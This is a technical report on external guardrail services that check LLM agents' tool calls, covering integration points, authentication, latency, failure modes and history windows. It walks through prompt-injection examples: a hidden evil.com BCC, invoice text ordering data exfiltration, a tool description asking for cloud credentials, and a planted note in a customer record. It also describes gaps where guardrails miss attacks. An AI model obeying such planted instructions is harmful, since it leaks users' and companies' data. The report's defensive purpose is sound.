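# External guardrail services for LLM agents: how they are called, how long they take and how they fail

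## What an external guardrail service does

An external guardrail service is a separate program that an AI agent system calls over a network to check whether a message or an action may go ahead. The agent system describes its next step, the service returns a *verdict* such as allow, block or modify, and the agent system acts on it. Companies have started to use these services because agents now send email, change records and run commands, and such actions are rarely as easy to undo as a bad chat reply is to ignore.

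In this report, an *agent* is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, with the software carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. The *calling system* is the software that requests a check from the guardrail service and enforces the verdict. It may be the platform that runs the agent, a gateway that relays traffic between an application and a model, or the application itself.

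### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An agent affects the world through *tools*, which are functions such as "look up a customer" or "send an email" that a developer describes to the model in advance. A *tool call* is the model's structured request to run one of these functions, with the arguments filled in. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange between model and software, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It runs as follows:

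1. The user sends a message.
2. The software combines this message with the earlier conversation and the list of tools, sends the whole to the model, and receives the model's output.
3. That output is either an answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a proposed tool call.
4. If it is a tool call, the software executes the function.
5. The software appends the tool's result to the conversation.
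6. The software calls the model again with the longer conversation, and the cycle continues from step 3.

A single user message can set off many rounds. Bolin mentions that there could be hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply. The useful time for a guardrail to check a call is between steps 3 and 4, after the model has written out the exact call and before it runs.

Every message in the conversation has a *role*, a label for where it came from. The four common roles are system (standing instructions), user (the person's messages), assistant (the model's output, including its tool calls) and tool (results from tools). Some OpenAI models use a fifth role, developer, for the application's instructions, and keep the system role for information such as the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff. When instructions conflict, OpenAI gives priority to system, then developer, user,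 assistant and tool.

So text in a web page or an incoming email, which reaches the model as a tool result, should carry very little authority. But the model has to apply the ranking itself, and it does not always do so. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, in which they hide instructions in content that the agent will read, in the hope that the model follows them.

### An email with one recipient too many

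Microsoft's documentation for developers building guardrail services for Copilot Studio, its product for making custom agents, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent asks which customer, and the user answers John Doe. The agent then uses a tool to look up the customer's email address by name and gets one result. Next, the model proposes a call to the email tool with that address in the "to" field and a second address, at the domain evil.com, in the BCC field, although the user didn't ask for a BCC.

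Microsoft does not explain how the second address got in, and nothing in the sample conversation accounts for it. The most obvious possible cause is prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario with a similar ending. An insider plants instructions in a shared document. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file that the insider has no right to see, and then tries to email the contents to an outside domain.

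When the agent tries to send John Doe's email, Copilot Studio holds the email tool back and sends the guardrail service the proposed call, along with context such as the recent conversation and earlier tool results. The service could find the call suspicious because the address breaks a rule, such as one against sending customer mail to unknown domains, or because the call doesn't match the request, since the user named one recipient and the email has two. In Microsoft's sample answer, the service blocks the call for the first kind of reason, a noncompliant address in the BCC field. Copilot Studio then does not run the tool. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the agent stops processing and notifies the user of the block. If the verdict had been "allow", the email would have gone out and the user would have seen no sign of the check.

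### What "external" rules out

A guardrail service is "external" if the calling system sends its question over a network to a separate program, which sends back an answer. The service may or may not be run by another company. Microsoft lets customers write their own service, use Microsoft Defender (Microsoft's own security product), or buy from another security provider. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* documents an example of the third option, in which Copilot Studio sends each proposed tool call to a service run by CrowdStrike, a security company. An external service can also run on the same machine as the system that calls it, and agentgateway, a proxy for traffic to language models, supports this setup.

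Developers have other ways to restrain an agent, and most real systems combine several. The one most similar to an external service is a rule inside the agent's own software. Cloudera's *Custom Guardrail*, for example, lets developers write Python functions that run before and after each call to the model and can stop the call by raising an error. Such rules are quick. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating agents, benchmarks built-in checks and reports an average of about 0.24 milliseconds for one that searches the prompt for sensitive patterns. The system's own developers measured this, replacing the language model with a mock to isolate the time the checks took. A service called over a network is unlikely to be as fast.

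A built-in rule isn't separate from the agent, so anyone who can change the agent's code can usually change the rule too, and each new agent needs its own copy. With an outside service, an administrator can put one check in front of many agents. Microsoft says this takes no code in Copilot Studio. The two arrangements can overlap, since one of Cloudera's Python functions may itself call an outside service. The function is then part of the calling system, and the service makes the judgement.

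Instructions in the prompt take even less effort to add. OpenAI advises developers to use the system prompt to describe when the model should and should not use each function. Bolin writes that Codex opens each conversation with a message explaining file permissions and when to ask the user before running a command. But an instruction only works if the model follows it. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, a finance agent reads every message that arrives in an invoice mailbox, and its instructions limit it to invoice data and basic finance questions. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden text instructing the agent to search its internal documents for sensitive information and mail the results back. The agent may accept this as a valid request and add both steps to its plan. Defender receives a description of the search before it runs and blocks it. These scenarios are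 Microsoft's own illustrations of its product, so they show how the check is meant to operate but not how often it succeeds.

Ordinary permissions do not solve the problem either. A *sandbox* limits where a program can act by confining it to certain files and network connections. *AgentTrust* (2026) treats sandboxes as necessary but separate from a judgement on the action itself. The agent in John Doe's case is allowed to send email, so its permissions do not stop it from sending an email it shouldn't.

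The remaining alternative is to review the records afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes checks before execution, which decide whether a proposed tool call should proceed, from checks after execution, which examine logs and side effects for debugging, audit and recovery. Copilot Studio records every exchange with the outside service, and Microsoft suggests that administrators use these records to find vulnerable agents and to judge how well the service performs. Miller (2025), of the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, likewise advises customers to review their agent logs regularly. With John Doe's email, though, the company would learn of the hidden copy from the log only after it had been sent.

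But an outside service has drawbacks. The calling system has to send it parts of the conversation, and Microsoft warns that a provider may process or store this data outside the customer's region. The agent also depends on a second system, which can be slow, unavailable or wrong.

### Terms for delay, failure and error

In a *synchronous check*, the calling system waits for the verdict before it continues. If the service takes 0.4 seconds to answer, the agent's step takes 0.4 seconds longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on a guard model for tool calls, points out that a guard that audits every tool call adds its delay to every step of the agent's loop. The calling system could instead let the action proceed and read the verdict later, but then the check could not prevent the action.

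Response times vary from call to call, so engineers describe them by percentiles. *P50*, *P90* and *P99 latency* are the response times that 50, 90 and 99 percent of calls do not exceed. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* reports a benchmark of 10,000 calls to the pattern-searching check, with one item to redact in each call. The P50 was 0.22 milliseconds and the P99 was 0.40 milliseconds, so about 100 calls took longer than 0.40 milliseconds. The average, 0.24 milliseconds, does not show how long those slower calls took.

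The *timeout* is the longest time the calling system will wait for a verdict. In Copilot Studio it is one second. Without a valid verdict, the calling system can *fail open*, which means letting the action proceed, or *fail closed*, which means stopping it. Suppose that 2 checks in 1,000 get no valid answer. A system that fails closed stops both tool calls, even though both were probably harmless. A system that fails open runs both unchecked, so if one of them is John Doe's email, it sends the hidden copy.

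A service can also answer in time but be wrong, in one of two ways. The *false-block rate* is the share of permitted content that the service blocks. If it blocks 20 of 1,000 legitimate tool calls, the rate is 2 percent. The *miss rate* is the share of forbidden content that it allows. If it allows 5 of 50 malicious calls, the rate is 10 percent. A single accuracy figure can obscure a high miss rate. This service is right on 1,025 of 1,050 calls, or 97.6 percent, yet it lets through one attack in ten. A service that allowed everything would have a false-block rate of zero and a miss rate of 100 percent.

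### From chat filters to checks on actions

Guardrails began as filters for conversation. Two widely cited systems date from 2023. NeMo Guardrails lets developers program the rules of a dialogue, and Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify another model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Some product documentation still uses the term in this older sense. For example, agentgateway's *Guardrail webhook guide* explains guardrails as the validation of a model's input and output content.

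For a chatbot, this covers most of what can go wrong, because text is all the system produces. It fits agents less well. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a shell command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, but what matters is that the deletion can't be reversed. NeMo Guardrails supports checks on tool calls, but *AgentTrust* objects that its rules do not account for sequences of several steps. *AgentTrust* presents a competing tool, so its account of earlier ones deserves some caution. The same problem arises with John Doe's email, where the sample call contains two addresses and no message text, so a filter for harmful language would have nothing to flag.

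Around 2024, researchers began building guardrails that check an agent's actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) lists GuardAgent (2024), AGrail (2025) and ShieldAgent (2025). Each is an agent that checks another agent's behaviour against a list of requirements, mostly within one kind of work, such as browsing the web or handling medical records. *ToolSafe* instead proposes a single trained model that judges each tool call before it runs and is not tied to one domain.

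In September 2025, Microsoft announced a public preview of an external security check for Copilot Studio agents, available to all customers by 10 September. Copilot Studio already had built-in defences against prompt injection. The new feature also let a security system chosen by the customer approve or block an agent's planned actions. Microsoft's example was an agent that plans to send an email containing too much information. By January 2026, Microsoft was describing every tool call as a high-risk event that Defender inspects in real time. It reasoned that an agent with tools is in effect a program that can execute code, and that anyone who influences its plan can influence what it executes. It is unclear whether the feature has left preview. itelio, which reposts Microsoft's notices to customers, gave 10 December 2025 as the date for general availability, but Microsoft's undated setup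 guide labels the feature a preview and warns that preview features are not meant for production use.

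## Where in the agent system the check is called

In Copilot Studio, the platform calls the guardrail service just before a tool runs. In other systems, a developer can write the call into the application's own code, or a gateway can make it. The choice affects who has to change their software, who holds the keys, and which parts of the agent's work the service can examine. Those parts are the user's input, the model's output, the tool call, the tool's result and the *tool definition* (the description of a tool that the model receives in advance).

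Tool definitions are worth checking because they can contain hostile instructions. A developer normally writes them, but many agents take tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that run in separate programs. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, documentation for a commercial guardrail service, describes a weather tool whose description tells the model to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and pass them as the city name.

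### The application calls the service

Lakera's customers call its service from their own code at every step of the agent loop. One round goes as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the application submits it to Lakera before the model receives it or at the same time.
2. The model proposes a tool call. The application submits the call, along with the conversation so far, before it runs the tool.
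3. The tool returns a result, which the application submits before the model reads it.
4. The model writes its answer, which the application submits before the user gets it.

In Lakera's example of step 2, a customer asks a support agent about an order, and the model proposes to export a customer's records to an outside email address. The service flags the call because nothing in the conversation justifies it and because the arguments contain a bank account number and a social security number. The application then has to block the call, and if the developer forgot to write the code for that, the export goes ahead.

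This arrangement can cover all five parts, but only if the developer submits every step. Lakera raises detections only on the most recent exchange in a conversation, because it assumes the application submitted the earlier ones when they happened. An application that skips the check for several steps can't make up for it with one request at the end. Lakera also doesn't screen system and developer messages, because it treats them as trusted. If a developer pastes text from a web page into the system prompt, Lakera won't screen that text.

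If the customer's policy turns on the check for tool definitions, Lakera's service examines every definition each time the application sends it. Lakera recommends checking definitions before the model first receives them, for example when the agent connects to an MCP server, and again whenever they change. Customers can exempt a legitimate tool that the service has flagged, but the exemption depends only on the tool's name and description, so it stays in force if someone later changes the parameters. Lakera warns that instructions can be hidden anywhere in a definition.

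Grafana's *Set up guards* describes a version that takes less coding. Grafana sells monitoring software, and its customers add a library to their application that contacts Grafana before each model call. An administrator writes the rules in a web interface and can edit them without changing the application. The guards are off by default, so the developer has to switch them on.

Grafana offers a filter that blocks tools by name or by their arguments, such as a shell command containing "rm", which deletes files. By default, though, the library runs guards only in a "preflight" phase before the model call, when the model has not yet proposed its next tool call. The filter would find that call in the conversation one round later, when the application has normally already run the tool. Developers can choose other phases, but Grafana does not explain what they are, so anyone relying on the filter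 would need to test whether it stops a new call in time.

With either product, developers have to add the guardrail calls to each application and give it access to the service. In Lakera's examples, the application sends a secret API key with each request. A company with ten separately written agents has to add the calls and manage the keys in ten places.

### A gateway calls the service

Many companies send all their model traffic through a gateway. NeuralTrust's *Portkey*, a guide to connecting a guardrail service to the gateway of that name, describes Portkey as routing requests to model providers and handling credentials, retries, caching and logging. The gateway contacts the guardrail service by *webhook*, which is a web request that one system sends automatically to an address the customer has registered. The sequence is:

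1. The application sends the gateway a request for the model, containing the conversation and the tool definitions.
2. The gateway sends the relevant content to the guardrail service and waits for a verdict.
3. If the verdict permits, the gateway forwards the request to the model provider.
4. The model's response returns to the gateway, which sends it to the service for a second check.
5. The application receives the response and runs any tool call in it.
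6. The application adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends the next request, which starts again at step 1.

Although the gateway in this sequence does not sit between the application and its tools, it can prevent a tool call by withholding the model response that contains it. The service receives the tool's result in the next round, before the model reads it, so it can catch instructions hidden in the result but cannot undo anything the tool did.

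The major gateways support a check on each side of the model call. Portkey's *Bring Your Own Guardrails* calls these two points "beforeRequestHook" and "afterRequestHook". In agentgateway's *Webhook API reference*, the service has one address for requests and another for responses, and Traefik's *LLM Guard* has separate rules for each. But an administrator may configure only one side, and some products offer only one. Cloud APIM's *Webhook* describes a webhook that can run only before the prompt goes to the model. With a check only on requests, the service would not receive the tool call with the hidden recipient in John Doe's email until the next request, after the application had sent the email.

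An application needs little new code because it sends its model requests to the gateway's address instead of the provider's. With LiteLLM, another widely used gateway, the application can also specify a guardrail in each request. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* turns the guardrail on by default in its sample configuration for Pillar Security, a company that provides such checks, so developers do not have to remember to request it.

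Guardrail providers do more of the integration work. LiteLLM used to require them to submit code to its own project, but now lets them build one web endpoint to a published format instead. If the formats don't match, someone has to write an adapter. Portkey expects a true-or-false verdict, but NeuralTrust's service uses a different format, so NeuralTrust puts a small adapter between them. Traefik instead lets the administrator write a template that converts each request into the format the service accepts.

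The gateway holds the credentials for both the model provider and the guardrail service. An agentgateway sample configuration includes the model provider's key alongside the webhook's address, while Traefik's example reads the provider's key from a separate secrets store. Portkey and LiteLLM can identify themselves to the guardrail service by sending a key in a header, and Traefik can also present a certificate. Portkey tells customers to put the webhook at a publicly accessible address, so a service that didn't check the header would answer requests from anyone who found the address.

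Keeping the provider's key in the gateway also means an application without its own key cannot skip the checks by contacting the model provider directly.

Some gateways can also carry traffic between agents and their tools. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* lists checks before an MCP tool call, during it, and on the result before the model receives it. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* describes a similar feature that lets a remote policy service inspect arguments and results. Such a gateway can block the tool call itself rather than the model's request for it. But it can't intervene when the agent calls a function inside the application's own code, because that call doesn't use MCP.

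### The agent platform calls the service

In Copilot Studio, neither an agent's builder nor the administrator who protects it has to write code. A user's message, or an event such as an incoming email, starts the agent. Copilot Studio's *orchestrator*, which uses a language model to plan the work, selects a tool and fills in its inputs. Copilot Studio then checks the call with the external guardrail service before running the tool.

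An administrator turns this on for an *environment* (a container that holds a set of agents) or for a group of environments. According to Microsoft, different environments can use different services. The provider does the programming and must build its service to Microsoft's specification. Customers can choose Defender, CrowdStrike's service, or one from the security companies Zenity and Palo Alto Networks.

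Microsoft's accounts differ on how often the check happens. According to the announcement, Copilot Studio sends the agent's plan to the service before the agent starts carrying it out, which suggests one check per plan. The setup guide describes a check before every tool call, and Defender's researchers also describe checks before knowledge searches and topics, which are conversation flows that the agent's builder defines in advance. The check probably runs before each action, because that description is more specific and the interface includes an identifier for the individual step of a plan.

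Copilot Studio runs the check only for agents that use *generative orchestration*, in which a model chooses the tools. It skips "classic" agents, which follow fixed flows written by a person. An administrator who turns on protection for a whole environment could easily assume that it covers classic agents too.

### What each position allows the service to check

The table below compares one product for each position. "As context" means the service receives the material along with a proposed tool call but cannot block that material separately.

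| | Application calls: Lakera | Gateway calls: LiteLLM | Platform calls: Microsoft's Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Yes | Yes, before the model call | As context only |
| Model output | Yes | Yes, after the model call | No check on the final answer |
| Tool call | Yes, before the tool runs | Yes, before the application receives it | Yes, before the tool runs |
| Tool result | Yes, before the model reads it | Yes, in the next request to the model | As context for a later tool call |
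| Tool definition | Yes, whenever the application sends it | Yes, before the model call | As context, for the proposed tool only |
| Who changes code | Each application's developers | The guardrail provider, or whoever writes an adapter | The guardrail provider |
| Who holds the credentials | The application | The gateway | The customer's Microsoft identity system, with no stored secret |

The entries for Lakera and LiteLLM list the checks each product supports, and a particular installation may run fewer. Lakera runs a detector on a tool result only if the customer's policy assigns it there. LiteLLM does not check a new tool call if the administrator has enabled only the check before the model call.

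A check covers only traffic that passes through the point where the system calls it. For example, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview for Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents, in which a gateway for tool traffic calls Defender by webhook before an agent acts. According to Trent's configuration guide, this protection applies to calls that go through Microsoft's Work IQ tool servers or through MCP tools the customer has registered. It does not cover agents that use other tools.

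### What the Copilot Studio check leaves out

Judging by Microsoft's interface, Copilot Studio would call the service only twice in the John Doe conversation, once before the agent looks up the customer's address and once before it sends the email. It would not call the service when the user writes the opening request, when the agent asks which customer to email, or when the lookup tool returns the address.

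The service cannot keep a malicious prompt away from the model, because the model has already processed the prompt and proposed an action by the time of the check. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, a setup guide for CrowdStrike's guardrail service, states this explicitly. If the prompt leads only to a harmful text answer, with no tool, topic or knowledge search involved, the service is never called. Copilot Studio's separate, built-in defences against prompt injection still apply.

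The external service receives the user's prompt, though not before the model does, and can block a tool call because of what the prompt contains. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives a different impression, describing the integration as an assessment of users' prompts in which the service tells Copilot Studio to block a malicious one. Palo Alto Networks also supplies a test message that should always produce a block, consisting of a special marker and the word "hi". A greeting would not obviously cause an agent to use a tool. The orchestrator might start a topic or a knowledge search in response, which would explain why the test works, but neither Microsoft nor Palo Alto Networks says so.

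Tool results can also go unchecked. CrowdStrike notes that Copilot Studio calls CrowdStrike's service before a tool runs but not after, so the service does not scan what the tool returns. Suppose John Doe's customer record contained a planted note telling the agent to copy all mail to a second address. The model would read the note before the service had checked it. Copilot Studio would include the record as an earlier tool output in its next request, so a service that reads those outputs might notice the note before the email went out. But if the agent's next step were to show the record to the user, Copilot Studio would not send another request.

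A provider may narrow the check further. Copilot Studio sends CrowdStrike's service the user's prompt and the recent conversation, but Pangea states that the service analyses only the tool's name and inputs. In John Doe's case, a rule against unknown email domains could still catch the second address, but the service could not detect that the user had asked for only one recipient.

These limits come from where Copilot Studio makes the call and from each provider's choices. Other Microsoft products let Defender inspect more. Microsoft says that a preview feature inspects user prompts, tool calls and tool responses for agents managed through Agent 365. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* describes how Defender checks Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents that run on a user's own computer. Defender uses *hooks*, points at which the agent's software lets another program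 step in, to examine the prompt, the planned call and the tool's output as the agent works.

### How the two sides establish trust

A request to the guardrail service can contain private conversations, and Copilot Studio sends it to whatever address the administrator enters. The service, in turn, has to make sure that the request comes from a customer's agents and not from a stranger. Microsoft's setup deals with this before the first check:

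1. An administrator registers an application in Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing identities and sign-ins. The registration gives Copilot Studio an identity to use with the service.
2. The administrator adds a *federated identity credential*, which tells Entra ID to accept proof of identity from a named issuer in place of a password. It includes a string that encodes the customer's organisation and the service's address. Microsoft supplies a script that carries out both of these steps.
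3. The provider authorises the registered application. With Zenity, the customer enters the application's ID in Zenity's console, and Zenity adds it to a list of permitted callers.
4. A Power Platform administrator, who manages the family of Microsoft products that includes Copilot Studio, enters the same ID and the service's address and presses Save.

When a user presses Save, Copilot Studio tests the connection by obtaining a token from Entra ID and contacting the service. The settings do not save if the registration is faulty or the provider has not authorised it. The provider has to build a *validation endpoint* for this test, separate from the one that checks tool calls. The validation endpoint receives an empty request with a token and reports whether the service is working.

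A successful test shows that the service is reachable and accepts the token, but not that it can recognise a bad tool call. The block message from Palo Alto Networks tests the whole route from the agent to the verdict and back. Pangea suggests sending the agent a message that triggers a tool, then looking for the event in CrowdStrike's console.

Setup can involve several people. CrowdStrike's version needs a senior administrator to approve its application in the customer's Entra ID and someone to configure Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* tells the security team and the Power Platform administrator to exchange the service's address and the application's ID. It also warns that if the company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but the alerts don't appear in its portal. The security team could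 then be unaware that the check is blocking calls.

Once the connection is set up, every check carries a *bearer token*, a credential that Entra ID issues to Copilot Studio. The service has to verify the token and confirm that it comes from an authorised application. Microsoft lets the provider choose the method and suggests a list of permitted application IDs or roles. The administrator has no long-lived API key to store. Such a key, if stolen from an application or gateway, would typically work until someone replaced it.

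Requests also carry a *correlation identifier*, a unique code for tracing. If the provider records it, engineers on both sides can find the same check in their logs, which helps when a customer asks why an email wasn't sent. Microsoft's documentation includes the identifier in the sample request for a tool check but not in the list of headers above it, so a cautious provider would record it when it arrives but not require it.

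Each request includes the interface version as a date, such as 2025-05-01. Microsoft regards all the current versions as compatible, so it asks providers to keep track of new versions without rejecting them and to tolerate fields they do not recognise. A service that accepts only the exact format it was built for could start returning errors when Microsoft adds a field. The customer's error setting would then determine whether the agent's tools ran unchecked or did not run at all.

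## What the agent sends and how much history to include

A guardrail service can judge a tool call only by the information in the request, so someone has to choose a *history window*, the part of the earlier conversation and tool results sent with each check. A longer window gives the service more to compare the call with, but it costs more, sends more private text to the provider, and makes many guard models less accurate.

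### The request for John Doe's email

Microsoft's sample request for this email contains the following fields:

| Field | Content in the sample | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| User message | "Send an email to the customer" | Yes |
| Thought | The planner's reason for choosing the tool: "User wants to notify customer" | No |
| Chat history | The opening request, the agent's question and the answer "The customer is John Doe" | No |
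| Previous tool outputs | The address that the lookup tool returned | No |
| Tool definition | The email tool's name, description and parameters, including "to" and "bcc" | Yes |
| Input values | The customer's address in "to" and the evil.com address in "bcc" | Yes |
| Conversation metadata | Identifiers for the agent, the user, the organisation, the conversation and the step | Yes |

The user message in the sample is the first one in the conversation, so the service receives the opening request even if Copilot Studio leaves out the chat history. But the customer's name is only in the chat history, because the user gave it two messages later. Microsoft's reference table describes the user message field as the original message "sent by the agent", which is probably a mistake, since the sample attributes the same words to the user.

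The model that planned the call also writes the thought. The thought can help an investigator understand a strange action, but it may be misleading if the model has followed injected instructions. In the sample, the thought covers the email to the customer and doesn't mention a second recipient. A service could count that omission against the call, but it would be risky to count a plausible thought in the call's favour.

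Each earlier tool output includes the tool's name and the values it returned, but not the inputs the agent gave it. The service therefore receives the lookup's result, customer@foobar.com, but not the name the agent looked up, John Doe. If the agent had looked up a different customer by mistake, this part of the request would look the same. A service could recover the name by keeping its own records, because Copilot Studio also sent a request for a check before the lookup, and that request contained the name. The conversation identifier links the two requests.

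The metadata also includes a flag showing whether the agent is a published version, so the service can treat tests differently from live use. Another field identifies the event, if any, that started the agent.

The interface has no field for the builder's instructions to the agent. If the finance agent described earlier proposed a search unrelated to invoices, the request would not include the instruction that limits it to invoices. The provider would have to get such rules another way, for instance by asking the customer to enter them as a policy.

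Microsoft describes the chat history and tool outputs as "recent" without specifying a number of messages, a size limit or a time limit. Both fields are optional. A provider therefore can't assume that a restriction from the start of a long conversation will still be in the request, and would have to run long test conversations to find out. The documentation also spells one field two ways, as "previousToolOutputs" in the sample and "previousToolsOutputs" in the reference table. A service that looked for the wrong name would miss every tool result, probably without an error, since the field is optional.

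### What LiteLLM sends

LiteLLM is a gateway, so it builds its guardrail requests from model traffic. It extracts the text from each message and sends it as a plain list, together with any images and tool calls. When it checks a request before it reaches the model, it also sends the tool definitions and, for chat traffic, can include the full messages with their roles. The roles are important for catching prompt injection because, without them, "copy all mail to this address" looks the same whether it came from the user or a web page.

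When LiteLLM sends the model's response to the guardrail service, it leaves out the full messages and the tool definitions. In John Doe's case, the service would receive the proposed email with both addresses, but not the user's request to compare it with. The service would receive the full conversation only with the next request to the model, which is normally too late to stop the email.

A provider could work around this by storing the messages from the first check and looking them up when the response arrives. It could match them using the trace identifier that LiteLLM attaches, which can link several model calls in one conversation. However, the provider would then be storing customers' conversations, which it might prefer to avoid.

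Even on the input side, "full" means everything the application sent to the model. Applications often shorten or summarise old messages to save money, and the service then gets the shortened version.

### Four ways to handle history

The simplest design sends only the latest message or tool call. This takes little compute and works for checks that don't depend on context, such as a search for credit card numbers, but it fails when the problem lies in a combination of steps. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes users who split a prohibited request into harmless-looking questions, or who collect minor facts that together identify a person. Each message passes when checked alone. Agents can do the same with tools, for example by fetching a customer's name, address and account number in three separate calls.

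Sometimes a guard model can't process an agent's full history at once, because each model has a limit on how many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) it can read at a time. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on a guard model for agents, reports that ShieldGemma, an older guard model, has a limit of 8,192 tokens and failed on complete records of agents' work. The researchers had to split each record into turns and count the whole record as unsafe if ShieldGemma flagged any exchange between the user and the agent.

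A fixed window sends the last few steps, or as much recent text as fits in a token budget. *AgentRewind* (2026), a paper on undoing agents' mistakes, uses a token budget for a model that reviews each proposed action. When the text is too long, the software drops the oldest context first but always keeps the task and the proposed action. Without this exception, the window would eventually drop the task.

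The calling system can also send the whole conversation on every call. This is easy to build, since the application already keeps the conversation for the agent's own model. The service receives the full history each time, so it doesn't need to store anything between calls. But the requests grow as the conversation continues, and a long task may exceed the guard model's context window.

The last design has the service store the history. NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, a guide to the NeMo Guardrails server, describes how this works:

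1. The application sends a first message, "My name is Alice", with a thread identifier of 16 to 255 characters.
2. The server stores the message under that identifier.
3. The application sends "What is my name?" with the same identifier and no earlier messages.
4. The server retrieves the thread, and the model can answer "Alice".

This server passes the conversation on to a model and returns the model's answer, so it is a gateway with built-in checks. A service that only gives verdicts could store history in the same way, though. According to NVIDIA, the customer has to set up a database for the threads, threads don't work when the server streams its answers, and the microservices version of the product doesn't support them yet.

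A service that stores the conversation can also end up with a copy that differs from the agent's. If a request fails before it reaches the service, the copy lacks a step, and if the calling system sends the request twice, the copy may contain the step twice. LiteLLM advises customers to turn on automatic retries only for services that can safely receive the same input again, such as classifiers that keep no state.

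### Lakera reads the history but screens only the end

Lakera combines two of these designs. The application sends earlier messages because some of Lakera's detectors use them as context, but only the last interaction can trigger a detection. In Lakera's example, a user asks about the weather in London, the model calls a weather tool, the tool returns a result and the model writes a reply. When the application submits all of this, the last interaction is the tool's result and the model's reply.

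Lakera's main reason for not screening the whole history is that an application can only act on a new problem. Suppose a user tries a prompt injection in the second message, and the application blocks it but keeps it in the conversation. If the service screened the whole history, it would flag that message on every later call, and the application could not easily tell whether a flag was for the old message or a new one.

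Coralogix's *Guard API*, documentation for another commercial service, similarly has the developer pass in the message history and choose whether to guard the latest user message or the latest assistant message. Coralogix tells developers to write tool calls and tool results into the messages as ordinary text, while Lakera keeps tool calls in a separate structured field and checks each one individually.

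For tool calls, Lakera has a detector named Dangerous Deviation, with three requirements:

- The request must include the conversation history, because the detector compares the call with what the user asked for.
- The tool call must be in the final assistant message.
- The request should include the tool definitions. Without them, predictions may be worse and explanations more limited.

The detector flags a call if the action is dangerous and nothing in the user or system messages justifies it. An action that is off-topic but harmless passes. Tool results can't justify a call, because Lakera treats them as untrusted. In John Doe's case, the email would send data to an outside address that the user never mentioned, so the detector should flag it. It should still flag it if the customer's record contained a planted instruction to copy all mail to evil.com, because that instruction would arrive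 as a tool result.

This makes the user's messages the most useful part of the history. If an application sends Lakera only the proposed call to save money, it leaves out the text that could justify the call, so legitimate calls are more likely to look unjustified.

### What each design costs in tokens

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each step adds 500 tokens to the conversation. If the calling system sends only the latest step, each check contains 500 tokens and the 30 checks total 15,000.

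If the agent sends the whole history each time, the first check contains 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the thirtieth 15,000. The 30 checks average 7,750 tokens and total 232,500. If the agent sends only the five most recent steps, the first four checks contain 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and the other 26 contain 2,500 each, for a total of 70,000.

In general, let *n* be the number of steps, *t* the new tokens per step and *w* the number of steps in the window, with *n* at least as large as *w*:

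| Design | Total tokens | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step only | *tn* | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Window of five steps | *t*(*wn* − *w*(*w* − 1)/2) | 70,000 | 145,000 |
| Whole history | *tn*(*n* + 1)/2 | 232,500 | 915,000 |

Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the total tokens sent to the guardrail if each call includes a window of recent history, but almost quadruples them if each call includes the whole history. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) finds the same pattern in training, where a guard model that has to recognise attacks at any stage of a conversation is trained on the conversation up to each turn. For 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user turns, this took 15.7 million tokens, compared with 169,000 for training on a single list of the user's messages from each conversation.

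The formulas leave out text that the calling system repeats on every call. If ten tool definitions take up 2,000 tokens, sending them with each of 30 checks adds 60,000 tokens. That is a small addition if each check includes the whole history, but it is four times as many tokens as sending only the latest step. Copilot Studio avoids most of this by sending only the definition of the proposed tool.

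Storing the history in the service reduces what the calling system sends, but the guard model may still read just as much. The calling system sends 15,000 tokens in all. If the service gives its model the full thread at every step, the model still reads 232,500 tokens, and longer inputs take longer to read. To reduce that total, the service has to avoid reprocessing earlier parts of the thread at each step.

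A typical session with the coding agent Claude Code grows beyond 100,000 tokens, so *AgentTrust* proposes a way to avoid rechecking the whole context each time. Its software divides the context into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each. It compares these with fingerprints from earlier checks to decide whether to reuse an old result, check only the changes or start again. This should work well for a conversation that only grows at the end. However, a check on the changes alone may miss a conflict with something much older, so the saving depends on how much old context the service includes in each check.

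### How a short window causes both kinds of error

A fixed window drops the oldest messages, which in an agent's task are often the ones that state what the agent may do. In the email example, the guardrail can then block a permitted email or allow a forbidden one.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email John Doe his contract and BCC the company's outside lawyer. The agent spends eight steps finding the contract, checking the terms and converting the file, then proposes the email. If the service receives only the last five steps, it doesn't receive the user's request. It detects a confidential document going to an outside address that nobody seems to have mentioned, and blocks an email the user wanted.

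Suppose the user begins with a restriction, such as "never copy anyone outside the company on customer mail". Ten steps later, the agent reads a note in the customer's file saying that a consultant should receive copies, and it adds the consultant to the BCC field. The window of recent steps sent to the service contains the note but not the restriction, so the copy looks routine and the service allows an email that the user had forbidden.

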